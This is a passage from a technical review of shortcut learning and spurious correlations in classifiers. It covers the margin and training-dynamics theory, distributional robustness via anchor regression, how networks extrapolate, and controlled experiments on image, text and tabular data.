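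To check the idea on real images, Lim and colleagues defined availability as the alignment between a set of labels and the kernel's leading patterns. They measured it for a pretrained ResNet-18 on 500 training images each from Waterbirds and a set of celebrity faces. In both datasets, shortcut labels had higher availability than the true labels. This evidence is partly circular, because they chose the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions on test images. Cleaner evidence comes from digits with a small patch in the corner, where enlarging the patch from 1×1 to 7×7 pixels raised the shortcut's availability.

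A fixed kernel also leaves out how real networks change their internal features as they train. Li and colleagues make this criticism and model training as a game in which examples reinforce either a shortcut part of the network or a core part. In their experiments on coloured digits, the network learned the colour quickly and the digit only later. Adding random noise to the images strengthened the shortcut, which fits the idea that networks use noise to memorise exceptions to the shortcut. Smaller batches weakened it. Their theory predicts that training on the full data set at every step favours the shortcut and that small batches favour the core feature, but it assumes that the network contains a separate part for each.

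### Where the accounts agree and where they stop

In every account, training favours features that lower the loss quickly or with small weights, whether or not their correlation with the label will hold on new data. The accounts differ on what would have to change for training to stop relying on the spurious feature.

| Account | Where it applies | What would remove the reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy core feature | Any method that finds the best predictor for the training data | A core feature that determines the label |
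| Geometric skew | Linear max-margin classifiers | Conflicting examples that cost as much to fit as the whole data set |
| Statistical skew | Linear classifiers after a finite training time | Equal numbers of aligned and conflicting examples, or exponentially longer training |
| Memorised noise | Linear max-margin classifiers with many noise coordinates | More conflicting examples per dimension, or a weaker spurious feature |
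| Availability | Nonlinear networks, with proofs only for very wide ones | A core feature that is easier to extract than the spurious one |
| Cluster size in the kernel | Linear networks trained with squared error | Clusters of equal size, or clusters without scatter |

Several of these causes can operate at once. In Waterbirds, few images have a background that conflicts with the bird, and the backgrounds cover more pixels than the birds. A network trained on this dataset has enough capacity to memorise the conflicting images, and its training stops after a finite time. Longer training would reduce the statistical skew but give the network more time to memorise. No existing theorem predicts how much a deep network will rely on a given background, because the proofs cover only linear classifiers or networks whose kernel never changes. The evidence for deep networks comes from experiments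 that change one property of the data at a time.

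## How does the error grow as the spurious feature is strengthened past its training range?

### An exact solution for classification

Once training has left weight on a spurious feature, the error depends on how strong that feature is at test time. This error can be calculated exactly for the four-point data set of cows and camels. Nagarajan and colleagues solved the training dynamics on this data set for B = 1, using zero initial weights, the exponential loss, and gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps).

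The solution is easiest to follow through the margins. At B = 1 every aligned example has margin $a = w_{\text{core}} + w_{\text{sp}}$ and every conflicting example has margin $c = w_{\text{core}} - w_{\text{sp}}$. The average loss is $p\,e^{-a} + (1-p)\,e^{-c}$, and gradient flow changes the margins at the rates

$$\frac{da}{dt} = 2p\,e^{-a}, \qquad \frac{dc}{dt} = 2(1-p)\,e^{-c}$$

(The paper's appendix prints the second equation with a sign slip that puts a in place of c in the exponent, but the solution below it is right.) Neither equation involves the other margin, because at B = 1 the input vectors of aligned and conflicting examples are at right angles. The first equation makes $e^a$ grow at the constant rate 2p, and the second makes $e^c$ grow at the constant rate 2(1 − p). After training time t, therefore,

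$$w_{\text{core}} + w_{\text{sp}} = \ln(1+2pt), \qquad w_{\text{core}} - w_{\text{sp}} = \ln(1+2(1-p)t)$$

Both logarithms are positive for every t above 0, so the classifier labels every training example correctly as soon as training begins. This depends on the training scale B being close to 1. With p = 0.9 and B above about 1.12, the classifier initially mislabels the conflicting examples.

Now let the background have scale $B'$ at test time. A conflicting example has margin $w_{\text{core}} - w_{\text{sp}}B'$, which reaches zero at the failure threshold. In terms of the training margins a and c just found, this threshold is

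$$B^* = \frac{w_{\text{core}}}{w_{\text{sp}}} = \frac{a + c}{a - c}$$

The table gives this threshold for several correlation strengths, as a multiple of the training scale.

| Training time t | p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 | p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.86 | 1.43 | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 22.9 | 3.83 | 1.52 | 1.07 |
| 10,000 | 45.3 | 7.92 | 3.31 | 1.89 |
| 1,000,000 | 68.0 | 12.1 | 5.31 | 3.20 |

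Training accuracy is 100% in every cell. Yet at p = 0.999 and t = 100, a background only 7% stronger than in training is enough to make the model classify a cow on sand as a camel. Time t is the number of steps multiplied by the step size. With the step size of 0.001 that Nagarajan and colleagues used in their simulation of this data set, t = 100 takes 100,000 steps.

Longer training helps slowly, because the core weight grows only like ln t once the spurious weight has levelled off. For large t

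$$B^* \approx \frac{2\ln t + \ln(4p(1-p))}{\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

Each tenfold increase in training time adds about 2.1 to the threshold at p = 0.9 and about 1.0 at p = 0.99. The training time needed therefore grows exponentially with the scale the classifier must tolerate. At p = 0.99, tolerating a background ten times its training strength requires t of about 48 billion. This logarithmic growth in the threshold reflects the same 1/ln t decline that Nagarajan and colleagues proved for easy tasks in general.

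The choice of loss makes little difference. Under the logistic loss the aligned margin satisfies $a + e^a = 1 + 2pt$, and the conflicting margin satisfies the same equation with 1 − p in place of p. Solving these numerically for p = 0.9 gives thresholds of 3.55 at t = 100 and 7.91 at t = 10,000, slightly below those in the table.

### From the threshold to an error rate

On the four-point data, the error rate is zero below the threshold. Above it, the classifier gets every conflicting example wrong and every aligned example right, so the error rate equals the share of conflicting examples in the test set. That share is 10% if the correlation strength stays at 0.9, and 100% if every background points to the wrong label. Strengthening the background further adds no errors but makes the classifier more confident in its wrong answers, so the logistic loss on a conflicting example grows almost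 in proportion to $B'$.

Real cows vary, which smooths the step. Suppose the core feature of a test picture is the label times a normal variable with mean 1 and standard deviation s, and keep the trained weights as they are. The error rate on conflicting examples becomes

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{B'/B^* - 1}{s}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With s = 0.3 the error rate is about 5% at half the threshold, 50% at the threshold and 95% at one and a half times the threshold. The rise can therefore look sudden even when the margin falls in a straight line.

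The four-point data are also a favourable case, because their threshold rises without limit as training continues. Geometric skew removes that hope. A conflicting training example with margin m has margin $m - w_{\text{sp}}(B' - B)$ once the scale changes, so it fails at

$$B' = B + \frac{m}{w_{\text{sp}}}$$

In the max-margin classifier, the hardest examples have margin m = 1. When conflicting examples are very rare, $w_{\text{sp}}B$ is about 1 or more, so a conflicting example with m = 1 is misclassified once the spurious feature reaches about twice its training scale, or sooner. Longer training only brings the weights closer to those of this classifier.

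### Regression has no ceiling

A classifier can at worst get every example wrong. In regression the prediction itself moves with the spurious feature, and the error can grow for as long as the feature does. Take a version of the regression example of Arjovsky and colleagues in which $X_1$, e and u are independent standard normal variables:

$$Y = X_1 + e, \qquad X_2 = Y + u$$

$X_1$ is the core variable and $X_2$ is an effect of Y. Each differs from Y by noise of variance 1 (e for $X_1$, u for $X_2$), so least squares gives them equal weight and predicts $(X_1 + X_2)/2$. The prediction error is (e − u)/2, which gives a mean squared error of 0.5, compared with 1.0 when predicting Y from $X_1$ alone.

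At test time, add a constant d to $X_2$ and leave everything else as it was. The error of least squares becomes (e − u − d)/2, with mean square

$$0.5 + \frac{d^2}{4}$$

while the rule based on $X_1$ stays at 1.0. The advantage of least squares is gone at d = 1.41, which is less than the standard deviation of $X_2$ in training (1.73). At d = 3 its error is 2.75, and at d = 10 it is 25.5.

Dropping $X_2$ altogether is not the best response to a shift of known size. A rule that puts weight b on $X_2$ and 1 − b on $X_1$ has mean squared error

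$$(1-b)^2 + b^2 + b^2d^2$$

If the shift may be +d or −d, the best weight is b = 1/(2 + d²). At d = 1.41 the weight is 0.25 and the error is 0.75, which is lower than under either of the other two rules. At d = 10 the weight is about 0.01 and the error is 0.99, so the feature is hardly worth using.

### How large a shift least squares covers

Suppose the training data come from two laboratories, and the instruments add s to $X_2$ in one and subtract s from it in the other. In *Anchor regression*, Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2019) use the term "anchor" for a variable, such as the laboratory, that influences the other variables but is not influenced by them. Their method splits the prediction error into a part that the anchor predicts and a remainder, then minimises the mean square of the remainder plus γ times the mean square of the anchor part.

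In the example the anchor part is bs in size, so the method minimises

$$(1-b)^2 + b^2 + \gamma\,b^2s^2$$

This is the earlier formula for the error under a shift, with d² = γs². Choosing a penalty weight γ therefore means preparing for shifts up to $\sqrt{\gamma}$ times the size seen in training.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues proved that the same duality holds for linear systems with many variables, hidden causes and even feedback loops. Write $P_A$ for the projection onto the anchor, M for the matrix that describes how the anchor pushes each variable, and v for the shift at test time. For every vector of coefficients b,

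$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[((\mathrm{Id}-P_A)(Y - X^{\top}b))^2\big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[(P_A(Y - X^{\top}b))^2\big] = \sup_{v \in C^\gamma} \mathbb{E}_v\big[(Y - X^{\top}b)^2\big]$$

where $C^\gamma$ contains the shifts with $vv^{\top} \preceq \gamma M\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[AA^{\top}]M^{\top}$. For a single shifted variable this means that v² is at most γ times the mean squared shift in training.

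At γ = 1, the two terms on the left add up to the ordinary mean squared error. Least squares is therefore the best linear rule for shifts up to about the observed size, but this guarantee does not extend to larger shifts. Covering a shift ten times as large requires γ = 100.

Their worked example has a hidden cause H. The anchor A is +1 or −1 with equal chance, the noise terms are standard normal, and

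$$X = A + H + \varepsilon_X, \qquad Y = X + 2H + \varepsilon_Y$$

Raising X by one raises Y by one, but X also carries information about H, so least squares gives X a coefficient of 1.67. The table gives the mean squared error, calculated from these equations, when a fixed shift d replaces the anchor's contribution to X.

| Shift d | Anchor effect removed first (γ = 0, coefficient 2) | Least squares (γ = 1, coefficient 1.67) | Anchor regression (γ = 5, coefficient 1.29) | Causal coefficient (γ → ∞, coefficient 1) |
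|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 28.0 | 14.3 | 6.1 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 103.0 | 47.7 | 12.2 | 5.0 |

Least squares has lower error than the causal coefficient for shifts up to d = 2. Anchor regression with γ = 5 has the lowest worst-case error over shifts up to 2.24, and its error stays below the causal coefficient's until 3.46. The causal coefficient's error is the only one that doesn't grow with the shift, but on unshifted data it is higher than the other two.

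The causal coefficient protects only against shifts in X. When Rothenhäusler and colleagues also shifted H, it did worse than least squares at every shift strength. No coefficient protects against every kind of shift, so it matters which variables are likely to shift.

### Shifts in new directions

The duality covers only directions in which the anchor moved the variables during training. In the original example nothing had ever shifted $X_2$, so s is 0 and no value of γ changes the result. The training data don't even show that $X_2$ is spurious. Consider a second system, in which $X_2$ equals $X_1$ plus noise of variance 2, and

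$$Y = \frac{X_1 + X_2}{2} + \text{noise of variance } 0.5$$

This system produces the same joint distribution of $X_1$, $X_2$ and Y, but $X_2$ is now a cause of Y, so adding d to $X_2$ raises Y by d/2. Least squares keeps its error of 0.5 at every d, while the rule that uses only $X_1$ has an error of 1 + d²/4. The same shift therefore requires opposite responses in the two systems, and no amount of training data from one source is enough to distinguish them.

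Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, worked out how well any method can do in this position. They assume a linear model and a known limit on the size of the true coefficients. Let γ′ bound the squared size of the shift in new directions, and let $C_{\ker}$ be the largest possible norm of the part of the true coefficients that the training data leave open. If a rule has coefficients of norm k along the new directions, those directions contribute

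$$\gamma'\,(C_{\ker} + k)^2$$

to its worst-case error. The worst case is a true coefficient with the opposite sign to the one in use. Setting k to zero is therefore the best protection against large new shifts, but it still leaves an error of $\gamma' C_{\ker}^2$, because the ignored variables may really affect Y. This error is linear in γ′, and so quadratic in the length of the shift. In directions that did vary during training, by contrast, the lowest achievable error levels off as the shift grows.

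Anchor regression and least squares both keep some weight on the new directions. In simulations by Kostin and colleagues, the errors of the two methods rose at similar rates, much faster than that of the best rule. The same trend appeared in gene-expression data, where the task was to predict one gene's activity from three others after training on unmodified cells and cells with one of those three switched off. Anchor regression was among the best methods when the test cells had the same gene switched off. As the share of test cells with a different gene switched off increased, it fell further behind a method that allows for unseen directions.

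### Rare shifts

A training set can also contain a large shift that hardly affects the average. Londschien (2026), in *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts*, gives an example with two input variables. The first shifts by ±1 in 90% of the data, and the second shifts by ±3 in the other 10%. The mean squared shift is 0.9 in both directions, so least squares covers shifts up to the root-mean-square size, about 0.95, in either direction. This is slightly less than the common shift and less than a third of the rare one.

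Ordinary anchor regression covers the rare shift only if γ is at least 10. That also prepares the model for shifts of 3 in the first variable, which never occurred, and lowers accuracy on the common data. Londschien replaces the average in the penalty with the average over the worst fraction α of settings, known as the conditional value at risk (CVaR). With α = 0.1, a penalty weight of 1 is enough to cover the rare shift.

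Londschien tested this on New York taxi fares, training on about six million trips from July 2019 and testing on 202,790 trips from April 2020, during the pandemic. The pickup zone served as the anchor. For linear models, boosted trees and neural networks, lowering α and γ together reduced the average error in the worst tenth of zones while the overall error stayed about the same. However, the new method gives a noisier estimate. If the shifts follow an elliptical distribution, such as the normal, it has the same family of solutions as ordinary anchor regression and only adds variance.

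### Linear continuation in deep networks

A linear model must continue in a straight line beyond its training range, but a deep network's training data may not determine how it should continue. According to a proposition in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026), no in-distribution test can distinguish between the possible continuations when noise dominates. The network's behaviour beyond the training range then depends on its architecture and training procedure.

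Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, studied networks with the ReLU activation. Any such network is piecewise linear, so it must eventually become linear along a ray from the origin. Their result concerns how soon. For a very wide two-layer network trained with squared error, at distance r along a direction v,

$$f((r+h)v) - f(rv) \to \beta_v h \quad \text{as } r \to \infty$$

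for any step h > 0, and the slope is within ε of its limit once r is of order 1/ε. In experiments with other depths, widths and learning rates, the predictions became almost perfectly linear just outside the training range, with an R² above 0.99.

This is harmless if the slope is right. Xu and colleagues proved that a network of this kind recovers a linear target everywhere if its training inputs include a full set of perpendicular directions and their opposites. The four-point data with B = 1 meet this condition. A wide ReLU network trained to convergence with squared error would learn the core feature exactly and ignore the background at every scale, even if only one picture in a thousand conflicts. The thresholds in the first table therefore come from the exponential loss and its slow convergence as well as from the data. With no conflicting pictures, the same network weights both features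 equally and fails as soon as a conflicting background exceeds its training scale.

For randomly drawn data, the corresponding condition is that the training distribution extends in every direction. Xu and colleagues point out that spurious correlations can violate this condition, because a dataset in which camels appear only in deserts lacks some combinations of features. When they restricted the training inputs to some directions, errors outside the training range became much larger, even though the target was still linear.

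Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, caution against applying the theorem to activations other than ReLU. The networks they measured with GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, diverged on both sides. A single GELU unit would suggest divergence on one side only, because its output grows for large positive inputs and approaches zero for large negative ones. Units such as tanh saturate, so the output of a tanh network levels off.

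Layer normalisation, which Transformers normally apply many times, rescales the activations inside a network to a standard size. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) uses the theory of very wide networks to show that a single such layer stops the output from growing without bound outside the training range. A bounded output can still be wrong. For example, dividing the input of a linear classifier by its length caps the score but never changes its sign, so a conflicting example still fails at the same threshold. The division also shrinks the core feature towards zero as the background grows.

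### Reversion to a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a different pattern. As inputs became less like the training data, predictions often moved towards a constant, close to the best prediction a model could make without seeing the input. For a classifier, this is the frequency of each class, and for regression with squared error, it is the average label. They saw this pattern on eight image and text data sets, with three loss functions, in both convolutional networks and Transformers.

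The explanation is that training inputs produce internal features that lie mostly in a small set of directions, and the weight matrices align with those directions. Features from unfamiliar inputs align less well with the weights, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer. Eventually the constant bias terms dominate the output. In the networks that Kang and colleagues examined, these terms added up to roughly the best constant prediction. Shrinking outputs can't be the whole explanation, because networks trained to predict a mean and a variance predicted a larger variance on unfamiliar inputs.

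For a strengthened spurious feature, the patterns lead to different expectations:

| Pattern | Conditions | Classification | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear continuation | ReLU or similar units, no normalisation, movement along a fixed ray | Conflicting examples fail past a threshold, with growing confidence | Squared error grows with the square of the shift |
| Bounded output | A normalisation layer or saturating units | Conflicting examples can still fail, with limited confidence | Error levels off, possibly at a high value |
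| Reversion to a constant | High-dimensional inputs whose features fall outside the directions the weights respond to | Predicted probabilities approach the class frequencies | Error approaches the variance of the labels |

In the regression example, the variance of Y is 2, so a model that had fully reverted to predicting the mean of Y would have an error of 2 at d = 10, compared with 25.5 for least squares.

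The two findings are compatible because they concern different changes to the input. Xu and colleagues follow an input outwards along one direction, while Kang and colleagues mostly changed the kind of input, using blur, noise, rotation, sketches in place of photographs or products in a new style. If a network relies on a spurious feature, its weights almost by definition respond to it. Strengthening the feature should therefore increase the signal, whereas reversion requires the signal to weaken. This makes linear continuation, or its bounded version, the better first guess, although pixels have a maximum brightness and an image may never get far enough out for the limit to matter.

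The exceptions that Kang and colleagues report fit this reading. Adversarial changes to handwritten digits, which an algorithm chooses to mislead the network, produced larger internal features and moved the predictions away from the constant. Impulse noise, an ordinary kind of noise that turns scattered pixels black or white, had the same effects on a network trained to estimate age from photographs of faces. Blurring the pictures moved its predictions towards the constant, but adding more impulse noise made it predict higher and higher ages. Kang and colleagues were not sure why, but suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles, in which case the noise strengthened a spurious feature.

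Their evidence for reversion is also of little use for judging single features. They averaged predictions over whole test sets and measured the shift by how easily another model could distinguish test inputs from training inputs. Such an average can hide a group of conflicting examples on which the network has become more confident. For one data set, of Amazon reviews, they kept only test reviews that the model had misclassified, so it is a poor guide to ordinary test data.

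One proposed safeguard is to train image classifiers to predict a reward of +1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten classes, the best constant prediction is −3.5 for each label and 0 for declining, so a network that reverts to it declines to answer. In tests on CIFAR-10 pictures, the networks declined more often as noise increased. A stronger spurious feature would make them decline less often if it raised the predicted reward for the wrong label.

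## What happened in experiments that strengthened a spurious feature on purpose?

### Changing the correlation

Most experiments change how often the spurious feature agrees with the label, but not how the feature looks. The best known is Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues built from handwritten digits. They gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and 5 to 9 the other, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a digit's shape predicts its label only 75% of the time. They then coloured each digit red or green so that the colour agreed with the label in 80% of images in one training set and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of test images.

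A small network trained by ERM classified 87.4% of the training images correctly but only 17.1% of the test images, far worse than guessing. A network trained and tested on the same digits in grey scored 73.0% on the test images. A rule that used only colour would score 85% on the training images and 10% on the test images. No rule based on shape and colour can beat 85% on new images from the training settings, so the ERM network had probably memorised some of the flipped labels.

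Colored MNIST is a noisy-core problem by construction, since colour is better evidence than shape in its training data.

Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, varied the strength of a spurious colour feature in a small simulation. A shape feature determined the label imperfectly, and the colour feature agreed with the label with probability p in training and 1 − p at test. As p rose from 0.5 to 0.98, training accuracy rose towards 99% and out-of-distribution test accuracy fell to 14%. A predictor that used only shape stayed near 85% in both training and test for every p.

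Part of that fall comes from changes in the test set. The test correlation is 1 − p, so conflicting examples grow from half of the test data at the start of the sweep to 98% at the end. Even a classifier with fixed weights would lose accuracy if it relied on colour at all. At p = 0.98, an OOD accuracy of 14% means that ERM got about 12% of the conflicting examples right, assuming it got nearly all the aligned ones right.

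*Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* (2026) reports a sweep on CIFAR-10 photographs that measured accuracy on clean images throughout. Training included a fixed penalty on large weights.

| Correlation strength in training | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78.2% |
| 0.8 | 74.8% |
| 0.95 | 58.5% |
| 1.0 | 10.2% |

Accuracy fell by 3.4 points over the first 0.3 of added correlation and by 48 points over the last 0.05. When the shortcut was perfectly correlated with the label, the network did no better than guessing among ten classes. Accuracy fell fastest as the last examples that conflicted with the shortcut disappeared, as expected from the theory of the two skews.

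The pattern appears in more than one architecture. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) used artificial images with four shapes and four textures, where the shape was the label. After training on images in which shape and texture were strongly linked, a small convolutional network scored 89.4% on images whose texture matched the shape and 5.6% on conflicting ones. A small vision Transformer scored 100% and 3.8%. Both scores on conflicting images were below the 25% expected from guessing because the networks followed the texture, picking the class it suggested on about nine in ten of these images.

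Text classifiers fail in the same way. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) compares ERM with Arjovsky and colleagues' invariant risk minimisation (IRM) on three text data sets, each with three kinds of artificially added shortcut. When the shortcut's correlation with the label reversed at test time, ERM was less accurate than IRM in all nine combinations, by 6.9 to 58.1 points.

Nagarajan and colleagues ran a test on tabular data, where the core features are strong enough for a linear classifier to make no test errors. The task was to predict a person's obesity level from 20 features such as height, weight and habits. Public transport use was almost unrelated to the label. They then drew a biased training set in which the transport feature agreed with the label in 581 cases and disagreed in 10. The max-margin classifier trained on this set scored 99.5% on test cases where the feature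 agreed with the label and 57.2% where it disagreed. Its weight on the transport feature, as a share of the whole weight vector, was about 15 times larger than before they introduced the bias. Unlike the failure on Colored MNIST, this one cannot come from a shortage of information in the core features.

A spurious feature's correlation and strength can also change together. In another test, Nagarajan and colleagues added a second channel of faint random dots to MNIST images. In training, each of the channel's 784 pixels agreed with the label only 55% or 60% of the time, depending on the source of the image. At test time every pixel agreed with the wrong class, and the network's accuracy fell to zero. Even at 55% agreement, the total number of lit pixels identifies the class in more than 99% of images. In training that total lies on average 39 or 78 pixels from the midpoint between the classes,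 but in the test images it lies 392 pixels away, on the wrong side. The total, as a feature, has therefore reversed and become five to ten times stronger.

### Brightening a line that every picture contains

The most direct test of magnitude uses a feature with no link to the label. Nagarajan and colleagues added a constant B to the middle line of the last of the three colour channels in every CIFAR-10 picture. To keep pixel values between 0 and 1 for any B from −4 to 4, they also added 4 to the whole channel and divided it by 9. This reduced the original picture's contrast in that channel to a ninth of its normal level.

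The line occupies only 32 of the 3,072 numbers that make up a picture. It raises those numbers by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 at B = 0.2, one of the two values used in training, and by 0.44 at B = 4. Brightening the line at test time reduced the accuracy of a 20-layer ResNet by at least 27 percentage points.

Brightening that channel did no harm once Nagarajan and colleagues had erased the faint copy of the picture from it, so unfamiliar brightness alone is not enough to cause the failure. The network must also have put weight on the pixels that change, which it will do if those pixels carry anything useful.

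In another version, half of the training pictures had a horizontal line in place of the vertical one, as if they came from a different camera. A network trained on this mixture lost less accuracy when the lines brightened. In the mixture, the pixels along each line vary independently of the class, so weights that respond to them now increase the training loss. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reports a related result for artificial data. The more widely the correlation between the spurious features and the label ranged across training settings, the better ERM did, both on OOD data and on its worst group.

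Gaussian noise in place of the brighter line caused little damage. Nagarajan and colleagues attribute this to the direction of the change. For example, if a change of fixed overall size is spread over the 1,024 pixels of one channel, it moves a linear classifier's score furthest when it lies exactly along the classifier's weights. Random noise of the same size typically moves the score only 1/32 as far, because the effects of its pixel changes mostly cancel. A network can therefore pass a test with random noise and still fail when a single line is made brighter.

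*CNS-Bench* (2025) also varies strength by degrees, using generated images of ImageNet classes in which a nuisance shift, a change that should not affect the class, grows along a continuous scale. It measures the failure threshold for each image by recording the failure point, the smallest shift at which the classifier gets that image wrong. The benchmark does not start from a feature planted in the training data, so an early failure could mean that the classifier relied on something that changed or only that the image had become unfamiliar.

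*Corner Cases* (2025) varies the size of the object instead. In a linear model, halving the core feature has the same effect on the sign of the score as doubling the spurious one, since only their ratio matters. The paper's examples fit this. Even a network fine-tuned on equal numbers of pictures from every group, which focused mostly on the object, misclassified a picture when the object was small. The evidence is a few heat maps of where the network focused, so it illustrates the effect but doesn't measure it.

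A test can also compare predictions on the same picture with and without the spurious feature. *Stable but Wrong* (2026) does this with a network that had learned to associate a small patch with automobiles. Adding the patch to 9,000 CIFAR-10 pictures of other things changed 33.5% of the network's predictions, compared with 1.2% for a network trained on clean pictures. Nothing else in the pictures changed, so the patch must have caused the changes in prediction.

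### Cats and dogs in blue and green

A colour can cause failure even when it is equally common in both classes. Nagarajan and colleagues took one colour channel from photographs of cats and dogs and split its brightness between blue and green. Bluish pictures had 95% of the brightness in the blue channel and 5% in the green, and greenish pictures had the reverse. They chose each picture's colour at random, regardless of the animal. Only about 20 of the 18,000 training pictures were greenish, but all the test pictures were.

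Accuracy fell by at least 20 points. Adding the two channels recovers the original picture whatever its tint, so a network could have solved the task without using colour. The drop was smaller when greenish pictures made up 10% of the training set.

Nagarajan and colleagues trace the failure to a correlation that the eye cannot see. Subtracting the green channel from the blue turns a bluish picture into a slightly dimmer copy of itself, and a greenish picture into a negative of such a copy. A pattern of weights that separates cats from dogs in the copies will tend to get the negatives wrong. Its output is therefore a spurious feature that agrees with the label in nearly all the training data, and the few greenish pictures are its conflicting examples.

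This account is informal, and a linear version of it predicts fewer errors than the network made. A max-margin classifier trained only on bluish pictures would weight the two channels 95 to 5, as the pictures do. On a greenish picture, the part of its score that depends on the photograph would shrink to about a tenth (0.095/0.905) but keep its sign. Errors would come only from the classifier's constant term, which does not shrink and could push many pictures into one class. The geometry of the difference feature alone therefore does not produce the 20-point drop, though such a drop is not surprising in a ResNet, which has many constant terms and nonlinear units.

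The same idea held in a version with MNIST digits. In the skewed training sets, most of each digit's brightness was in the first channel, and at test time all of it was in the second. Accuracy fell sharply, but it stayed much higher after training on digits split equally between the channels, or on two sources that favoured opposite channels.

These failures needed a more lopsided training set than Colored MNIST did. Nagarajan and colleagues attribute this to the size of the spurious signal. Colour gives a large signal in Colored MNIST because red and green digits are easy to tell apart. The difference feature has to separate cats from dogs, so its signal is small and is useful only if conflicting examples are very rare.

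### Duplicating the aligned examples

Both skews could have contributed to the results of all these tests, because making conflicting examples rare changes the geometry of the data as well as the number of examples of each kind. Nagarajan and colleagues separated the two skews by duplicating examples. They built a control set from clean images by making two versions of each, one with a spurious feature that agreed with the label and one with a feature that disagreed. They then created the skewed set by adding many duplicates of the aligned versions.

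For MNIST, the spurious feature was a second channel whose pixels were either all off or all on. For CIFAR-10, it was a pattern of coloured lines with ten variants, one assigned to each class. Each CIFAR-10 image appeared with all ten variants, so in the control set only a tenth of the examples had the variant assigned to their class.

| | MNIST control | MNIST skewed | CIFAR-10 control | CIFAR-10 skewed |
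|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct clean images | 30,000 | 30,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Aligned examples | 30,000 | 300,000 | 5,000 | 410,000 |
| Conflicting examples | 30,000 | 30,000 | 45,000 | 45,000 |

The aim was ten aligned examples for every conflicting one. The printed counts for CIFAR-10 give a ratio of about nine.

The duplicates increase the statistical skew but leave the max-margin classifier unchanged, because they only repeat conditions it already meets. The aligned and conflicting groups also contain the same clean images, so core features can fit either group equally easily and there is no geometric skew. Any difference between the trained networks must therefore come from the statistical skew.

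Nagarajan and colleagues found that networks trained on duplicated data were more vulnerable than their controls to changes in the spurious feature's scale, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. They trained a fully connected network on the MNIST sets and a ResNet on the CIFAR-10 sets, with the feature at a scale of 0.1 in some runs and 1.0 in others. They then changed the scale at test time and measured aligned and conflicting examples separately. (A sentence in the paper's appendix states the reverse for CIFAR-10, but the plotted results match the main text.) If every run lasted the usual number of passes through its data, the MNIST network trained on the skewed set also took 5.5 times as many steps as its control. More steps ought to shrink the effect of statistical skew, so the comparison may understate it.

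The argument about conditions is exact only for linear classifiers. For a deep network, "no geometric skew" may describe the data reasonably well, but it does not guarantee how the trained network will behave. In the CIFAR-10 control, for example, the training set had neither skew, yet changing the spurious feature still lowered the network's accuracy somewhat. Nagarajan and colleagues suspect that this remaining failure is related to how neural networks learn their internal features.

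### Failure without a spurious correlation

In *Evaluating the Impact of Geometric and Statistical Skews on Out-of-Distribution Generalization Performance*, Lynch, Kaddour and Silva (2022) built a data set without any conceivable source of spurious correlation between interpretable factors. Classifiers trained on it still did worse on OOD data than on ID data. This suggests that balancing classes and augmenting data would not be enough to close the gap. The gap could still come from correlations among properties that nobody has a name for, such as the blue-minus-green pattern in the pictures of cats and dogs, or from too few examples of some kinds of image, which can happen even in a balanced data set.

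Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Contamination*, offer a mechanism. They prove that a nonlinear network can learn background features that are independent of the label, even when the core features determine the label perfectly and lie in separate directions. In their model an input is

$$x = \sum_{j\ \text{core}} y\,z_j m_j + \sum_{j\ \text{background}} z_j m_j$$

where the $m_j$ are perpendicular directions, one for each feature, and the strengths $z_j$ are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. The label y multiplies the core features only.

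The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, each active only when its weighted input is positive. Early in training many neurons come to respond to one class and stay silent for the other. Only active neurons receive updates. For a neuron that favours the class $y_{\text{pos}}$, the push towards background feature j is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\mathbf{1}_{y = y_{\text{pos}}} - \mathbf{1}_{y \ne y_{\text{pos}}})\,\mathbf{1}_{\text{active}}\,z_j\big]$$

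If the neuron is always active, as in a linear network, the pushes from the two classes cancel. If it is active only for its own class, only that class contributes, and the push is about half the average of $z_j$. Training therefore adds the background to the neuron's weights along with the core features, although the background carries no information about the label. Zhang and colleagues call this feature contamination. They prove that the resulting network has almost no ID loss but a substantial OOD loss, and that a linear network in the same setting learns almost none of the background.

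Their theorem concerns a particular shift, in which the background strengths move from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0. Whether the same mechanism explains harm from a stronger background is less clear. Take a network with one neuron for each class and a single background feature of strength z,

$$f = \text{ReLU}(cy + bz) - \text{ReLU}(-cy + bz)$$

with c and b positive. For z between 0 and c/b the margin is c + bz. Beyond that point both neurons are active, their background terms cancel, and the margin stays at 2c however strong the background becomes. A negative z does the damage. It lowers the margin until, at z = −c/b, both neurons are silent and the network has no opinion. So in the symmetric case a reversed background is harmful and a strengthened one is not.

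But any difference between the two neurons' background weights breaks the symmetry. If the neuron for the positive class has background weight $b_+$ and the other has a smaller weight $b_-$, the model classifies every negative example as positive once z exceeds $2c/(b_+ - b_-)$. Like the background, the brightened line is independent of the label, so this effect could explain the lost accuracy in the balanced CIFAR-10 control, though no experiment has tested this yet.

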